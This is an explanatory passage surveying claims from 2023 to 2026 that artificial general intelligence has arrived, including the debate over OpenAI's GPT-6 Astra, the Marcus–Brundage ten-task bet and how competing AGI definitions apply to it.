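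Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann has proposed a lower, more exact threshold, which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI passes the "economic Turing test" for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. OpenAI's charter leaves open whether jobs should count by pay or by number, while Mann's rule counts them by pay. In the earlier example of an economy with 60 low-paid workers and 40 high-paid ones, a machine that could do only the low-paid jobs would fall short of Mann's threshold, because those jobs account for only 23% of wages.

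## Claims that general intelligence has arrived, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers and executives have claimed several times that a machine with general intelligence already exists. They were referring to different systems and used different definitions of general intelligence, or none.

### Early claims about language models

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They used the definition of intelligence in the statement by 52 experts that Legg and Hutter had discussed, which lists reasoning, planning and quick learning among other abilities. GPT-4's training data might have included the questions in ordinary benchmarks, so they made up unusual tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a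 nail stably. In another, it had to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. They concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of AGI.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" called GPT-4 an incomplete version of AGI, with good reason. Its definition of intelligence included planning and learning from experience, and it acknowledged that GPT-4 planned poorly and could not learn from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27% on their measure of AGI, with no points for storing memories.

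Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further and said that AGI had already arrived. According to Musser, they based this claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a lot about the world as well as grammar.

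Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do maths, play chess or compose music, so language and reasoning are at least partly separate in people. Agüera y Arcas replies that they are not cleanly separated in a language model, so people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. This describes the models fairly, and if that range is what makes intelligence general, the claim that general intelligence had arrived was true in 2023. But this definition sets no standard for how well a model must do these things, so GPT-4 meets it just as its much more capable successors do.

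### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published a comment in *Nature* titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing trial.) Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues rely on benchmark results and treat success in the Turing test as evidence of AGI.

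Their main objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, and their ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings.

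The news experiment shows a weakness, but it doesn't show that we need to look beyond behaviour. The models' overconfidence was visible in their answers, so a wider test of behaviour would catch it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of weakening the original meaning of AGI by equating it with benchmark scores or defining it in terms of useful work. The early definitions only partly support this charge. Goertzel and Pennachin stressed learning to solve new problems. But Gubrud's earlier definition was partly about the work a machine could take over from people, and Legg and Hutter, whom the reply cites as an authority, judged agents entirely by what they did.

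### A billion-dollar app

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "We've achieved AGI." *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the definition of AGI was Fridman's. Fridman had asked about an AI that could build a company worth a billion dollars. Huang accepted a looser version of this test. According to R&D World, it would be enough for an AI agent to create an app that went viral, was briefly worth a billion dollars and then died away. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

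Huang thought an agent could pass this modest test, but he did not show that one had. Passing also depends heavily on luck, since an agent that released thousands of apps might have one hit without understanding why people liked it.

Running a business over a longer period seems to be harder. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI managed on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without proper thought and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

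Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious than Huang that spring. He told an interviewer that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman said that people might eventually look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*), but left others to decide whether they agreed.

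OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, which would have had financial consequences a year earlier, he said the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

It is unclear which definition of AGI Brockman had in mind. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

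The description he gave in the spring is easier to check, because OpenAI published results for work on a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long per task. Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps. Some of these gains are large, but a system that fails more than half of the AutomationBench tasks is not yet one that can do almost anything people do on a computer.

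Astra's reliability also falls quickly on longer tasks. Huxiu reports that it could work independently for 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate.

On September 6, Huang congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips, expected to supply 400,000 more and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. These interests are a reason to want better evidence than Huang's word, though they don't make him wrong. He gave no definition this time, and he didn't explain how AGI could arrive in September if it already existed in March, as he had told Fridman.

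OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the same day calling for extreme caution. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep building more powerful models at full speed for much longer. His argument did not really contradict Huang's, since a model can be dangerous without being an AGI.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on general intelligence, responded on September 10. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and it compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. The list includes Turing's game, ARC-AGI-3 and tests involving robots, scientific discovery and self-driving cars.

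According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra an AGI. It separated tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. Much of the comparison concerns things that nobody had directly tested, and a missing result does not mean that Astra failed.

Astra's clearest success in a direct test was its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. This explains the ARC-AGI-3 result poorly, because the adapter used there gives the model no advice about the games.

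For the Turing test, the Society relies on results from earlier GPT models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both passed when prompted to adopt a persona, so it is reasonable to expect that Astra would too, but this is a prediction.

The Society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. To pass, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. The test was demanding for programs made of hand-written rules, but it is less useful for language models, whose developers often cannot explain even a dull answer in detail. A model might pass because it is hard to understand, without being especially creative.

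Other tests on the list require a body. In the coffee test, usually attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky also included a physical task in 1970, when he predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Astra has no body, so it cannot take the coffee test by itself. Whether that counts against it depends on the definition of general intelligence. Morris and colleagues, for example, do not require physical abilities.

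Nobody has tested Astra in every occupation, as Nilsson's employment test would require, but its result on the Remote Labor Index suggests it would fall well short.

The Society also warns against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then helped write the version that a computer checked. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

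### Ten tasks

The Society's list includes ten tasks from a bet that Gary Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence that a machine was general. They left out physical tasks and described the ten as a mixture of what one might expect of ordinary adults, experts and the most accomplished people.

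| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
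| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If the winner kept the money, Brundage's side would be a good bet only for someone who thought success was at least 91% likely. Judges chosen by both men will decide. They may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system to do it, provided that building one would take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Some tailoring to different tasks is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

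Marcus replied to Huang within hours of the September post. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that Marcus also asked about Huang's financial incentive. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus argued on his blog that Astra had made important progress in areas such as programming but still fell short of the usual definitions of AGI.

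In a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on the website Physics Forums, Marcus had already called Astra a genuine advance and said he would like to see it try the ten tasks. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them.

His count may be too strict. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for the video game task, although the benchmark's small-grid games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the proof-checking task, but one proof isn't enough because the task requires success with 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

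Forrester, a market research firm, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The bet's terms partly support this, since only six tasks are ordinary or expert ones, and a machine that did all six would still need two of the four hardest. If one of those two were checking proofs, the machine would also have to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a Nobel-quality discovery. Most people could not do any of these things, and we still regard them as generally intelligent.

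Superintelligence is the wrong word for this, because people do win Pulitzer Prizes and Oscars. More importantly, Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, not that a machine with fewer successes must lack it. Failing the tasks therefore cannot refute a claim of AGI.

### What else the critics wanted

Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power for simple questions. It would be more compact than a person and would learn better from less reading, which is a higher standard than human-level intelligence. His objection concerns how today's models got their abilities, so no benchmark score could refute it.

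Goertzel says that Astra helps him get more done, but that it does nothing he could not do himself and lacks a creative spark. The lack of creativity would be a serious gap under most definitions. His complaint that it does nothing he could not do is weaker, because if Astra could do everything he can, only faster, it would be at least human-level. The important question is therefore what he can do that Astra cannot.

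Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects many such gaps. He told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Anyone with access to Astra can test this prediction by giving it tasks that eight-year-olds can do. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, also said there was not yet enough evidence for AGI.

Forrester's analysts called Astra an early form of "competent" AGI because it could learn, collaborate and build tools. However, they found its collaboration unreliable and said that it still needed close supervision and retained what it learned only for a single session. Their standard differs from Level 2 in Morris and colleagues' grid, although the two have almost the same name.

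### One model under several definitions

The table applies the main definitions to Astra. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the evidence above, not official ratings.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | People can give it almost any request | Met, as it was by models in 2023 |
| Universal measure (Legg and Hutter) | Nobody can calculate an exact score, and the scale has no human level | No verdict possible |
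| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | More efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3 | Met for these games; unproven for every skill people can learn |
| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Needs full marks for all ten abilities, but what it learns lasts only for a session | Very probably not met |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Strong at many tasks, but well below professionals at some kinds of work | At least Emerging; Competent depends on which tasks count |
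| Economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Matched freelancers on about a fifth of projects | Not shown, and unlikely for work of this kind |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Promising evidence on two | Not met |

Some of these verdicts could change with better evidence. Two people who applied OpenAI's charter to the same list of jobs could disagree about whether Astra outperforms people at them, and they could settle that by running more tests. The dispute over what an eight-year-old can do is also factual.

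More testing would not resolve other disagreements. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on everything Astra can do and how OpenAI trained it, and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of its abilities, while Bach also cares about how much text and computing power it needed to acquire them.

Brockman and Marcus disagree about both what Astra can do and what would count as AGI. Brockman believes that Astra has reached AGI but hasn't said exactly what would show that it hadn't. Marcus has a demanding list of ten tasks and doubts that Astra can do them. Testing Astra on those tasks would show whether Marcus is right about its abilities, but Brockman could still reject eight out of ten as the threshold for AGI.

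Huxiu argues that the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, because people would stop arguing if a machine had reached it. Brockman has likewise admitted that the moment of general agreement OpenAI once imagined never came. But agreement would be a reliable sign only if everyone used the same definition of AGI. Astra could already be well past Agüera y Arcas's threshold and never reach Bach's, and people would still disagree about whether it was AGI.
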